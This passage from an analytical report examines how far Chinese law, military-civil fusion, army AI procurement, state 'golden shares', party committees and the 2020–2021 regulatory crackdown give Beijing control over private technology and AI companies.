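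Translations of Article 14 differ. Tanner's says the agencies may "demand" help, while the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* uses "request". The difference matters little in practice, because the law does not permit anyone to refuse. People who obstruct intelligence work risk up to fifteen days in detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Tanner notes that the law does not define obstruction, so a company cannot know whether politely declining would count. Other articles require the agencies to respect organisations' rights and allow complaints about abuses, but they provide no way to suspend an improper demand during a review.

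A May 2017 draft named "enterprises" among those who had to help, but legislators removed the word from the final version. This should not reassure companies much, because they still count as organisations and an intelligence officer can always approach their employees as citizens.

If an intelligence agency wanted Lanting's model to sort through intercepted messages, it could plausibly demand it under Article 14, and Lanting would have no good way to contest the demand. An army laboratory that wanted the same model to steer drones would have a weaker claim, because building weapons is not intelligence work, although Chinese law defines national security so broadly that an official might try. Lanting would not have to volunteer the model in either case before anyone asked. The laws therefore support the narrower duty that Ford described in 2019, to help when asked, but not the standing obligation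 that Pence and Pompeo described.

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, did consider a law on fusion itself. It had put a "promotion law" on its agenda by March 2012 and had a draft "development law" by the autumn of 2018, but according to Kania and Laskai the law made little progress in 2019 or 2020. One reason was that many ministries and military bodies had to agree. Officials had also not settled who should own inventions from joint work, or how technology should pass between defence and civilian companies. Meanwhile, Chinese experts complained that fusion lacked a proper legal basis. Rules that the army issued locally, for instance, did not bind anyone outside the army.

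Kania and Laskai conclude that Beijing would hardly need the new law if it could already do everything it wanted. They are right about a general system of sharing. A government that took whatever it liked would not need to work out who owns the patents, and the drafters were evidently trying to reassure companies as well as bind them. But the stalled draft is much weaker evidence about individual demands, because an official who wanted one company's software in 2020 did not have to wait for the legislature. Kania and Laskai also observe that the party-state has used its recent laws to extend and formalise its authority, not to limit it.

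### Data on paper

Officials may not get what they want even when a company cannot lawfully refuse their demand. According to Kania and Laskai, the Cyberspace Administration once asked the ride-hailing company Didi for data on its users. Didi was reluctant at first, then supplied the data as paper printouts, which were far less useful than a digital file.

The details of this story are uncertain. Kania and Laskai credit it to Sacks, but in her published version Didi initially refused to give data to law enforcement authorities investigating the murder of passengers. She mentions neither the Cyberspace Administration nor any printouts. These may be two episodes or two accounts of one, and Kania and Laskai are the only source for the printouts. In both versions Didi resisted an official request, and in Sacks's version many companies in democracies would have granted that request quickly.

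Tencent and Alibaba also refused to supply their customers' transaction data to a credit-scoring programme under the central bank. Sacks explains that companies can negotiate because an agency has to make each request individually and someone at the company reviews it. Local officials have to deliver economic growth as well as security, and do not want to ruin a major employer. Companies sometimes get friendly officials in one agency to hold off another. An agency that gets data may not share it with other agencies, and the central bank and the state planning agency have a history of withholding data from each other.

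These cases cannot show how often companies resist. Sacks reports that many do so routinely but keep quiet, because publicity would only make officials insist. Companies also have good reason to keep quiet when they comply, especially with a secret agency. All the examples date from before the crackdown, in which the Cyberspace Administration fined Didi heavily, and a company that had watched that happen might be less willing to resist.

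Sacks writes that if the government wants something from a company, it can eventually get it. Companies' resistance still matters for AI, because an official would find it much harder to spot an outdated model from Lanting than a stack of paper.

### Weinstein's reply

Emily Weinstein, an analyst at CSET, thought this kind of argument risked making Americans complacent. Her 2021 response, CSET's *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*, opens with two cases. Reuters had reported in late January that BGI Group, the world's largest genomics company, was working with the Chinese military, which probably gave the military access to foreigners' genetic data. A month earlier, the journalist Zach Dorfman had quoted a former senior CIA official on Tencent. The official did not think Tencent or its founder took orders from the Ministry of State Security, but said that "if at any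 point China's security services need assistance, they are providing it".

Weinstein acknowledged that China's leaders themselves said civilian and military efforts were still far from properly integrated, but she said civilian organisations across the country were already actively helping the armed forces. She also told a congressional commission in March 2021 that fusion was a "holistic approach to national development" (Weinstein 2021), which is much broader than weapons buying. If she is right, counting the private firms with weapons certificates misses much of the policy, including shared data, university research and the training of engineers.

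Kania and Laskai's study gives many examples of Chinese universities and technology firms working with the military. Several hundred universities receive military funding, teach military students or do defence research. Baidu and iFlytek helped organise a machine-reading contest, directed by the army's equipment department, to find techniques for military intelligence. Alibaba's cloud business apparently supported data centres for fusion projects, and one of its vice-presidents took part in a conference on military big data. Huawei worked on 5G with a military university, and Kania and Laskai suspected that it did more for the army than its executives admitted. Their summary of the study in Defense One (2021) adds that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. It also faults the Trump administration for trying to ban TikTok partly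 on the grounds that it actively participated in fusion, while producing little evidence of harm.

These links are real but vary a good deal in importance. A joint laboratory for command systems directly helps the army, while attending a conference does not. None of them shows that an official ordered Baidu to take part. The company may have wanted the defence group's business or goodwill, or thought it unwise to refuse.

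The two sides disagree mainly about how much help the army was getting and how worried Americans should be. They are closer on compulsion than the titles of their papers suggest. Kania and Laskai write that if the army or government wants a company's technology, pressure outside the law can force the company to give it up. The CIA official said nearly the same about Tencent, and this is the strongest reason not to be much reassured by the lack of a statute.

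Kania and Laskai also ask what such pressure can achieve. They think it works for particular inventions but fails as a way of running an industry. A modern weapon has tens of thousands of parts from many companies (the American F-35 fighter has nearly 1,900 suppliers), and its designers need those companies to report problems and suggest improvements for years. An officer can't secure that cooperation by seizing a component. The argument applies less well to a trained AI model, which can be valuable by itself and is easy to copy, though an army that also wants next year's model still needs the engineers.

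In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told the same congressional commission that military-civil fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States, and named AI among the technologies where it might have the most effect.

### What the army buys

The Chinese army publishes some of its contracts, so researchers can check who supplies it with AI. CSET's 2021 study *Harnessed Lightning* examined more than 66,000 procurement records that army units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. It found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. AI made up about 1.9 per cent of the army's own public contracts, which the study called a small fraction of the army's purchasing.

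McFaul and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They used keyword searches and language models to identify 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the army published in 2023 and 2024, and checked a sample of the models' output by hand. They defined AI broadly, counting virtual-reality platforms and logistics systems as well as drones and language models. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least twice, after combining subsidiaries with their parent organisations where they could.

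| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total stated value | Average stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies declaring no state ownership | 764 | US$100.8 million | US$170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | US$43.4 million | US$161,438 |
| State-owned companies | Not given here | US$242.9 million | US$747,340 |

Of the 338 repeat winners, 243 were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned. McFaul and colleagues call these "nontraditional vendors", and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. They won more contracts than either of the other groups, but the contracts were small and made up about 26 per cent of the stated value, against 63 per cent for state-owned companies. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The China Electronics Technology Group, Baidu's partner in the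 joint laboratory, won 90 contracts, the most among the state-owned companies.

This is a considerable change from the closed market that Kania and Laskai described, though their 2 per cent is not comparable with McFaul and colleagues' figure. Kania and Laskai reported the share of high-tech firms that did defence work, whereas McFaul and colleagues measured the share of the army's regular AI suppliers that were outside the state sector. That share could be high even if almost no private firms in China worked for the army.

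McFaul and colleagues also found that private bidders won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, compared with 63 per cent for state-owned companies, which suggests that the contest was not simply rigged. Both rates are overstated, because the notices name only the three most competitive bidders and the calculation covers only organisations that had already won at least two contracts. It therefore leaves out private firms that bid repeatedly and never won.

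Among suppliers without declared state ownership, iFlytek Digital won by far the most contracts, with 20, including one for a system to process and translate speech. It had been a subsidiary of iFlytek, a member of the AI national team, until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate owners included iFlytek executives. No other private supplier won as many contracts, so on the public record none of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent was a major direct supplier of AI to the army. Secret contracts could change that conclusion, and McFaul and colleagues think the public notices almost certainly understate what the army buys.

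Companies seem to want army contracts. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations that had bid for at least one, more than twice as many as won one. A small public contract can lead to larger, unadvertised ones, often with better margins than civilian work, and registered suppliers can also get subsidies. With so many willing bidders, the army has little need to compel anyone, at least for the goods it advertises.

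McFaul and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Beijing's policy produced these bidders. Two members of that team were more emphatic in a Foreign Policy article, which CSET's *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025) summarises as showing that China is rapidly integrating civilian innovation into its armed forces through fusion. The contract data support the claim that civilian firms supply the army, and they show that awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. But the data are not evidence that fusion is the cause, since an army that was spending more on AI would attract more sellers under any policy.

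The evidence on fusion is stronger for the power to take data or help from firms than for the other two powers. The intelligence law backs such demands, no independent court can block them, and critics of the "legal duty" argument concede that pressure would work without a law. Companies can delay, and they can hand over something less useful than the official wanted. There is much less public evidence of how often the army makes such demands.

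The evidence for the power to direct firms is weaker, and most of it concerns purchases. When the army pays iFlytek Digital for a translation system, it gets a company to build something it wants, but it does so as a customer, and usually a small one. An average contract of US$170,000 might pay for adapting an existing model, but it would fall far short of the cost of training a leading one. Award notices also do not record whether the finished product worked.

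In more recent public requests for proposals, the army describes its needs in surprising detail. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, published in February 2026, examines these requests, which include systems that recognise people by their walk and tools for making and detecting deepfakes. According to the study, the army was this open about sensitive projects probably because it was trying to reach commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry. It would have had no reason to advertise if it already knew what those companies had and could simply tell them what to build.

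## What control did 1 per cent shareholdings and party committees give?

Special management shares began as a way for the Chinese state to own less of a company. In a reform programme adopted in November 2013, the Party's Central Committee promised to experiment with such shares in important state-owned media companies, and to let private investors into state-owned film and television producers (available in English as China Daily's *Decision of the CCCPC on Some Major Issues*, 2015). Drawing on interviews with officials and government advisers, Wei (2023) explains in a Wall Street Journal article, *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies*, that the state would hand majority ownership of media and other firms to private investors but keep a small holding with special rights, so as not to lose control altogether. The British government had used "golden shares" in much the same way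 when it privatised companies in the 1980s.

The state had no majority to give up in the internet firms that later sold these shares. In those firms, the same arrangement raised the state's holding from nothing to 1 per cent.

### From state media to private platforms

In May 2016 China's media regulator met the main video websites and suggested that each sell between 1 and 10 per cent of its shares to a state-owned company, usually a broadcaster. According to Global Voices, the buyers would be able to screen programmes before release and help decide on investment and senior appointments. An executive at one website said the first version of the plan had been "more extreme".

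In *Govt mulls new ways to oversee video websites*, the Global Times reporter Ding (2016) quoted two Chinese commentators on why the government wanted this. One, a legal scholar, said existing rules only punished websites after the event. The other, who ran a telecoms news site, said the government would provoke a backlash if it punished websites every day or shut one at will.

The regulator also advised state groups to ask for at least 1 per cent of the shares, a board seat and the right to review content. The Irish Times reported this advice in January 2023, in a Financial Times investigation that is the best public account of how the shares work.

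In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration made special management shares part of its licensing system. Under the rules, translated in DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), online news services "meeting conditions" had to adopt the shares, with the details to follow. In *Internet News Information Service Industry Reshuffle?* (2017), Han Kun Law Offices asked whether there would be a minimum stake, and whether the state investor would get a board seat or a veto over news. The firm also read the rules as covering platforms that only spread news, such as Weibo and Tencent's WeChat.

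The fine for operating without a licence was at most 30,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a large platform, but regulators could also order the service to stop. ByteDance told the Wall Street Journal that its main Chinese subsidiary had to accept a special management share to get licences for its apps, so it could have refused the sale only by going without the licences.

### The main cases

Weibo, a social media platform similar to Twitter, has described its arrangement in its filings. Because its parent company is in the Cayman Islands and Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet services, a Beijing affiliate called Weimeng holds important licences. On paper, Weimeng's main shareholders are four employees of Weibo or its parent, Sina, who have signed their voting rights over to the group.

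In April 2020 a state investor paid 10.7 million yuan for 1 per cent of Weimeng. Weibo's *History and Corporate Structure*, part of a 2021 listing document, says the stake gave the investor the right to appoint one of three directors and to veto some content decisions and some future fundraising. The investor did not sign the contracts that bind the employees, so Weibo cannot vote the investor's shares and has no option to buy them. Weibo told investors that it still had effective control of Weimeng.

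The state investor belonged to the China Internet Investment Fund, which the Cyberspace Administration and the finance ministry set up in 2016, according to Reuters (Yang and Goh, 2021). A year after the Weibo deal, the fund and two other state bodies together bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary. The other two were the national broadcaster, China Media Group, and the Beijing city government's investment arm (BNN Bloomberg, 2021).

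In *After Beijing Takes ByteDance Board Seat, Tencent and Alibaba May Be Next*, Oster and Osawa described the ByteDance purchase as part of an effort to oversee all social media and news, and expected Kuaishou, a short-video company, to face similar action. Tencent, Alibaba and Kuaishou all later sold stakes. Sayari, which sells corporate data, traces several of the deals through business records in *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024). Asia Fund Managers' *China takes ‘golden shares’ in Alibaba; Tencent next* reports a second purchase at Alibaba.

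| Company | Date | Unit in which the state bought 1 per cent | State investor | Known or reported rights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | April 2020 | Beijing Weimeng Technology | Internet investment fund | One of three directors; vetoes over some content and financing | Weibo |
| ByteDance | April 2021 | Beijing ByteDance Technology | Internet investment fund, China Media Group and Beijing city | One of three directors; approval of the editor-in-chief | The Irish Times |
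| Kuaishou | 2022 | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | Beijing Radio and Television Station | New director with apparent ties to the broadcaster; Kuaishou denied it had a veto | Sayari |
| Alibaba | January 2023 | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | Internet investment fund | New director with the same name as a Cyberspace Administration official | The Irish Times |
| Alibaba | By January 2023 | Youku Film and Television, Shanghai | Zhejiang Media Group | One director | Asia Fund Managers |
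| Tencent | October 2023 | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | A company tied to the Cyberspace Administration | Not public | Sayari |

The Guangzhou purchase at Alibaba took place on 4 January 2023. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the regulator wanted tighter control over content on Youku, Alibaba's video service, and UCWeb, its browser. Tencent was still negotiating then.

### One director out of three

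The state investors paid 2 million yuan (about US$309,000) for their share of the ByteDance subsidiary. KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in TikTok owner ByteDance* reports that the subsidiary raised its registered capital, the sum its owners formally commit, from 10 million to 200 million yuan as part of the same change. The state's payment was therefore 1 per cent of the new registered capital and had little to do with what the business was worth.

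At a shareholders' meeting, a holder of 1 per cent of the votes cannot block any decision alone. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for the biggest decisions, such as merging the company or changing its charter, so opponents need more than a third of the votes to block one. The board seat is much more valuable, because it gives the state one of the three directors. But when the board decides by simple majority, the other two can outvote the state's director.

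A director without a veto can read the board's papers, question managers and warn the regulator about a plan before the company carries it out. ByteDance's board must meet at least once a quarter and whenever the state's director proposes a meeting. These arrangements help the government avoid surprises, but they do not let its director choose a strategy or approve a budget against the wishes of the other two directors.

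A veto lets that director block a proposal alone, but not pass one. The director may eventually get an acceptable candidate for a job by rejecting all the others, and can bargain by threatening to hold up other business. But a veto over research spending would not produce a research plan or engineers able to carry it out.

ByteDance's charter, which the Financial Times saw, gives the state's director special rights over content. The company needs the director's approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who acts as its chief censor. The director can also chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair. The first director was Wu Shugang, a Party official who had run the Cyberspace Administration's division for online commentary.

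The charter also gives the director a say in business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the distribution of profits, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay. These subjects could easily include AI, but the other two directors can outvote the state's director on some of them.

The evidence for other powers comes from anonymous accounts. People close to the subsidiary told the Wall Street Journal that the director could veto content on apps including Douyin. People involved in policy discussions said the government had bought the stake partly to have a say over TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which it did not want a foreign buyer to get. By March 2023 the state's director came from the regulator's bureau for data security and algorithms, which fits that account. If the account is right, the government was using the share to stop a sale of AI technology rather than to shape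 the technology.

ByteDance says the Chinese subsidiary neither owns any of its global business nor has input into it. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that the state had no stake in TikTok or in ByteDance's parent company. But The Wire China reports that at a congressional hearing in March 2023, Representative Dan Crenshaw cited golden shares "in TikTok's parent company" as evidence that the Communist Party controlled TikTok. Crenshaw had the wrong company, although pressure on ByteDance's managers in Beijing would not depend on which ByteDance company the state had invested in.

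A shareholder can also have more influence than its votes alone would give it. In *Governance by One-Lot Shares*, Cao, Xuan and colleagues studied a Chinese pilot scheme in which a quasi-official investor held a small number of shares in each of a group of companies. These companies had more dissenting votes from independent directors, less siphoning of money by insiders, less manipulation of reported earnings and better results from mergers than other companies did. The scheme was meant to protect small investors, so the results are not evidence about Party control. But managers and directors evidently paid attention to a shareholder with hardly any votes, probably because of its official connections.

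Official connections and a content veto did not ensure Weibo's obedience. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang points out in Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab* (2022) that the Cyberspace Administration fined Weibo 44 times between January and November 2021, although an investor backed by the same regulator had held a board seat there since 2020. The fines totalled just over US$2 million. In December the regulator summoned Weibo's executives, reprimanded them in public and fined the company again, and its shares fell by almost 10 per cent.

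Zhang's explanation is that boards decide on major transactions, whereas regulators mostly object to everyday conduct, such as how a company handles users' data or treats its workers. A director who attends a few meetings a year cannot supervise the moderation of millions of posts. If the state could not reliably get the content it wanted through its board seat at Weibo, where content was the whole purpose of its stake, a similar seat would be a weak way to run an AI laboratory.

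Zhang thinks a golden share might have made more difference at Didi, the ride-hailing firm. The Cyberspace Administration advised Didi to complete a security review before selling shares in New York, and Didi went ahead without one. A state director with a veto might have blocked the sale. Zhang assumes the director would have had that veto; without it, the other directors could have outvoted the state's.

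### State holdings in AI companies

By May 2022, the internet investment fund had put money into more than 40 technology companies, including the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and CloudWalk, a podcast service and a truck-booking platform. Zhang judged that most of these investments did not appear to be golden shares, and could identify board seats for the fund or its affiliates in only two companies, ByteDance and Weibo. Counting all the investments as golden shares could therefore exaggerate the state's hold over some of the country's leading AI firms.

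A share is "special" because of the rights attached to it, so the buyer's name and the size of the stake are not enough to identify one. Chinese company records do not label such shares, so Sayari looks for clues, such as a holding of exactly 1 per cent or the sudden arrival of a director from a government office. The fund aimed to manage 100 billion yuan, and its backers included the state-owned carrier China Mobile and the postal service. A fund of that size probably also makes many ordinary investments.

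Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, looked for state shareholders in the 15 companies of the AI national team. As of December 2024, the state held an average stake of 6.17 per cent. Ten of the companies had no state equity, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and SenseTime. Without the camera maker Hikvision, in which the state held 41.6 per cent, the average falls to about 3.6 per cent.

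These numbers somewhat understate the state's presence, because Cheng and Lim counted only shares in the parent company, or in the main operating company where there was no listed parent. The golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent are in subsidiaries, so both parents are recorded as having no state ownership. The count is also slightly inconsistent, because the text says the state owns equity in only three of the firms, while the table also lists state holdings of 23.72 per cent in Yitu, a facial-recognition company, and a very small stake in Qihoo 360.

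iFlytek is a better example of state influence over an AI developer than any of the known golden shares. When China Mobile bought into the company, iFlytek created a strategy committee with at least one member whom China Mobile nominates. The committee advises on long-term plans, major investments and research priorities. China Mobile also has a representative on the main board. But it agreed not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders, and the two companies signed a deal to cooperate on voice technology and customer service.

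China Mobile therefore had a say in iFlytek's research, but it was also a business partner with a commercial interest in the results. Cheng and Lim think that stakes like this make companies more responsive to official priorities, and that this can affect research spending. That is plausible, though they say they aim to explain how the relationship works, not to measure outcomes. A company partnered with a state telecoms group would have good reason to work on voice recognition whatever the official priorities.

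The golden shares originated in media policy, and companies accepted them in return for licences to publish. The state investors were usually broadcasters or vehicles of the internet regulator, which knows far more about censorship than about training models. Suppose the regulator's fund bought 1 per cent of Lanting, the imaginary company in Hangzhou, on ByteDance's terms. The director it appointed could reject Lanting's choice of chief censor and would learn early about plans for a new model. The director could also urge Lanting to spend more on research, but a board seat would not make it easier to tell whether a disappointing model was the result of idleness or bad luck.

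The arrangements have lasted, and Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the state investor's 1 per cent stake in Weimeng. There is little public evidence of such stakes in companies that mainly build AI models. Sayari warned in 2024 that the government could extend the system to other industries. Chatbots would be a natural place to start, since they produce text for the public and already need official approval. An extension on those grounds would again mainly concern the content chatbots produce.

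### Party committees

A company can have a Party committee without the state owning any of its shares. The Party's rules call for a unit wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to let it operate. Nearly all of China's large technology companies have one.

Under the Party's constitution, a party committee in a state-owned company discusses and decides major questions, while one in a private company is supposed to carry out Party policy, encourage the company to obey the law, bring employees together and support the firm's healthy development. Much of the committees' routine work is political education and recruitment. In his earlier job at the Cyberspace Administration, Wu Shugang had toured companies leading study sessions on the Party and Xi Jinping.

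A committee matters more when its leaders also hold management posts. At ByteDance, according to Sayari, the Party secretary, Zhang Fuping, was also editor-in-chief. The state's director has to approve whoever holds that post, so the committee and the golden share both gave the party-state influence over the person in charge of censorship. That meant real influence over what Douyin and the news app Toutiao show their users, but it does not establish General Dunford's much stronger claim that a Party cell would lead to a company's intellectual property reaching the army.

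More companies were also formalising the role of party committees in their charters. Wei reports research by the legal scholars Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt on companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. By 2022 about 37 per cent had amended their charters in this way, up from 6 per cent in 2018. These figures exclude Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which list their shares in New York or Hong Kong.

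*Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, an earlier study by Lin and Milhaupt, examined what such amendments contained. Some gave the committee real work, such as discussing major decisions before the board did, while others did little more than acknowledge that it existed. The Party had told state-owned companies to make these changes, but even they varied considerably in how much they adopted. Private companies had no such instruction, but some made changes anyway, especially those with political connections, and they tended to choose the symbolic clauses.

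A private company that voluntarily adds a symbolic clause to its charter shows loyalty while giving up very little. The clause does not reveal how the company would respond to an order that would seriously hurt its business. It might resist, believing it had already shown enough loyalty, or it might obey for the same reasons that made it want to look loyal. Charters are therefore weak evidence either way, and the rise from 6 to 37 per cent may reflect what companies thought was prudent more than who made their decisions.

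### Party-state capitalism and the firms' side of the bargain

The best-known account of these changes is *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021), by the political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai. It argued that China had moved beyond ordinary state capitalism, in which a government uses its companies and banks to promote growth, and that under Xi the Party's security and survival had come to take priority. It cited the growth of Party organisations in firms, the spread of state investment into private companies, and Beijing's political demands on foreign businesses. On this view, private ownership is no longer a guide to how independent a company is.

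The golden shares fit this account well. They began as a device for reducing state ownership and became a way to put officials on the boards of private companies, first in news and social media, where the Party felt most exposed. Wang's *Market Governance, Power Rebalancing, and Signaling* describes the shares as a way for the state to bring its regulatory aims into company decisions without new laws or formal nationalisation. Wang notes a limited American parallel in the special rights that Washington kept when Nippon Steel took over US Steel.

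Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, went further in 2021 and told Reuters that the policy was turning many technology companies into "SOE (state enterprise)-lite type entities". The comparison is loose, because known special rights over content do not make a company state-owned in any ordinary sense, and state-owned firms have not always followed government orders.

The thesis also helps explain why foreigners found it hard to believe that Chinese firms were independent. In a 2022 article, *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argued that measures Beijing took for its own security made other governments feel less secure and led them to restrict Chinese companies. A few months later Secretary of State Antony Blinken said on American television that in China "there's really no distinction between private companies and the state". But a ruling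 party that cares more about its own survival than about growth, and intervenes deeply in private companies, may still be unable to make them invent things.

One reply to the thesis is that companies gained from these ties. A platform that sold a share got its licences, and investors could hope that a state director would settle disputes before they became public. Cheng and Lim argue that the state also had reasons to keep its holdings small. AI companies need to make decisions quickly and raise private money, and visible state ownership would bring more suspicion abroad. The government gave up some control to keep the companies useful.

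The protection was not very dependable, though. The regulator fined Weibo even though its own fund had invested in the company. It also opened a surprise security review of the truck-booking platform Full Truck Alliance, another of the fund's investments, two weeks after the company listed in New York. As Zhang observes, several agencies regulate these firms and often compete with one another, so good relations with one agency may not protect a firm from another.

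Companies tried to choose their state shareholder. Executives at Bilibili, a video service, wanted a state body from Shanghai, according to people involved in the matter. Tencent pressed for one from its home city of Shenzhen instead of the Beijing fund that had bought into its rivals. Shenzhen officials had more reason to care about a large local employer. Sayari's records suggest that Tencent did not succeed. The buyer in October 2023 was a Beijing company whose legal representative also appeared in the network of firms holding the Weibo, Alibaba and ByteDance shares.

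## What did the 2020–2021 crackdown show?

Chinese regulators could coerce companies much more directly than through a board seat. Between November 2020 and July 2022, they halted what would have been the world's largest share sale, fined Alibaba and Didi a total of about US$4 billion, and removed Didi's ride-hailing app from the app stores. The leadership also ended profit-making in much of the private tutoring industry. American officials had already argued that no Chinese technology firm could refuse the Communist Party, and the crackdown tested that claim on some of the country's largest private companies.

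### From Ant to Didi

Shares in Ant Group, a payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, were due to start trading on 5 November 2020. The company expected to raise about US$35 billion, according to Fortune (2020). On 24 October its co-founder, Jack Ma, told a conference in Shanghai that China's state banks had a "pawn shop" mentality. He also called the Basel Accords, the international agreements on bank regulation, a "club for the elderly".

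On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. China Daily lists the regulators as the central bank and the agencies for banking and insurance, securities, and foreign exchange. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange told Ant, in its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), that the company "may no longer meet the conditions" for listing, because the regulatory environment had changed.

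It had changed the day before. Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, recounts that on the day of the meeting regulators issued a draft rule requiring a lender like Ant to put up at least 30 yuan of every 100 it lent jointly with a bank. Ant earned almost 90 per cent of its revenue from financial services, but investors had valued it like a technology company. The rule would have made Ant more like a bank.

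On 24 December the State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition authority, announced an investigation into Alibaba for forcing merchants to sell only on its shopping sites. A rival, JD.com, had complained about this in 2015. Large cases of this kind could take years, but the authority finished in four months. On 10 April 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4 per cent of its 2019 sales in China, as Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021) reports. The fine was three times the previous record, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Fined $2.8 Billion in Landmark China Antitrust Ruling* (2021). Alibaba said it accepted the penalty "with sincerity".

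The authority also sent Alibaba sixteen non-binding requests, some about treating merchants better. Alibaba promised to spend billions of dollars to lower merchants' costs. Four central agencies then summoned 34 technology firms and gave them a month to correct similar practices.

Didi listed in New York at the end of June 2021, against the advice of the Cyberspace Administration, and raised US$4.4 billion. Two days later the Administration announced a security review, and soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange, and in July 2022 the Administration fined it 8.026 billion yuan (US$1.2 billion) and its two top executives 1 million yuan each.

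DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022) translates the regulator's explanation, which lists sixteen violations, including the excessive collection of 107 million pieces of passengers' facial-recognition data. The regulator said there were also violations affecting national security, but kept the details secret.

Didi's fine was more than 4 per cent of its annual revenue, close to the legal maximum of 5 per cent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022). That maximum comes from the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, four months after the review of Didi began. The regulator applied both this law and the Data Security Law, which had taken effect in September, on the grounds that Didi's violations had continued. New rules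 required companies holding a lot of data to pass a security review before listing abroad, which closed the gap that Didi had used.

The most drastic measure came on 24 July 2021. The CPC Central Committee and State Council's *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training* (2021) required every company that tutored children in school subjects during the nine years of compulsory education to register as a non-profit body. Tutoring companies could no longer raise money on the stock market or take foreign capital. These rules applied whether or not a company had broken the law.

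### How a campaign works

Zhang attributes the suddenness of the crackdown to the long inaction before it. China's top leaders are powerful but not specialists, so they leave regulation to agencies whose officials depend on their superiors for promotion. Through the 2010s the leaders wanted internet companies to grow. In 2015 they adopted "Internet Plus", a plan to spread internet technology through the rest of the economy, which Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, had proposed. An agency that attacked a successful platform risked appearing to oppose the leadership, so complaints accumulated and the leaders heard little about them. In May 2020 the government was still promising "accommodative" regulation in its annual work report.

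According to Zhang, Jack Ma's speech infuriated senior leaders, and financial regulators then raised their worries about Ant with the top leadership. A newspaper affiliated with the central bank published rebuttals of the speech over three days. On 11 December the Politburo, the Party's inner group of leaders, made it a priority to strengthen antitrust enforcement and control the "excessive expansion of capital".

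Every agency now had reason to act, both to show loyalty and to win authority over a rich industry. The central bank cannot enforce the anti-monopoly law, but it published draft rules that threatened to break up dominant payment companies, a penalty the law did not provide. The industry ministry, which cannot enforce the law either, started its own six-month drive against unfair competition. The competition authority's antitrust bureau rose in rank and reportedly planned to grow from about 40 officials to 150 within five years.

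In many countries the companies would have gone to court. An American judge threw out federal and state antitrust suits against Facebook in June 2021. Chinese companies can challenge an agency's decisions, but few do, and Zhang told The Wire China that their unusual willingness to cooperate tends to lead agencies to overreach. Economic damage eventually stops a campaign. Share prices fall, investors leave, growth suffers, and the leaders signal that they want companies to prosper again. The agencies then become cautious, and the problems they ignore can build up until the next campaign. In *High Wire*, Zhang (2024) describes the system as hierarchical, volatile and fragile.

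This account fits the crackdown well, but Zhang developed it largely to explain the crackdown. She also applies it to other cases, such as Wuhan, where local officials suppressed early warnings about Covid-19 before the central government imposed drastic lockdowns. Its claims about what leaders knew and felt are the weakest part, because they rest partly on newspaper reports and are hard for outsiders to check.

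If Zhang is right, Beijing can get its agencies moving within days but has trouble learning what companies are doing and stopping at the right point. Ant's lending came to the leaders' attention only through a public quarrel, although the central bank had been drafting tougher rules since 2018. The leaders would probably find it even harder to follow what an AI laboratory was doing.

### Regulation or politics

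Some of the campaign looks like ordinary regulation. Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Enforcing Anti-Monopoly Law Against Big Tech in China*, describe the Alibaba fine as part of a worldwide effort to restrain large technology companies. (This Zhang is Alice Lingsheng Zhang, a different scholar.) They argue that Alibaba's exclusive deals harmed merchants, rivals and consumers. Three laws covered the practice, and Lu and Zhang suggest that the authority chose the anti-monopoly law because it allowed a fine of up to 10 per cent of annual sales. The other two capped fines at 2 million and 3 million yuan, which were negligible amounts for Alibaba.

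Regulators also had serious reasons to act against Ant. The central bank has to rescue failing lenders, and scandals at two private financial groups, Anbang and Tomorrow, had made it distrust opaque companies controlled by one owner. Shortly before its planned listing, Ant was worth about US$320 billion, more than JPMorgan. Angela Zhang told The Wire China that the government had strong, legitimate reasons in each case, and that it was "overly simplistic" to see the crackdown as a deliberate assault on private business.

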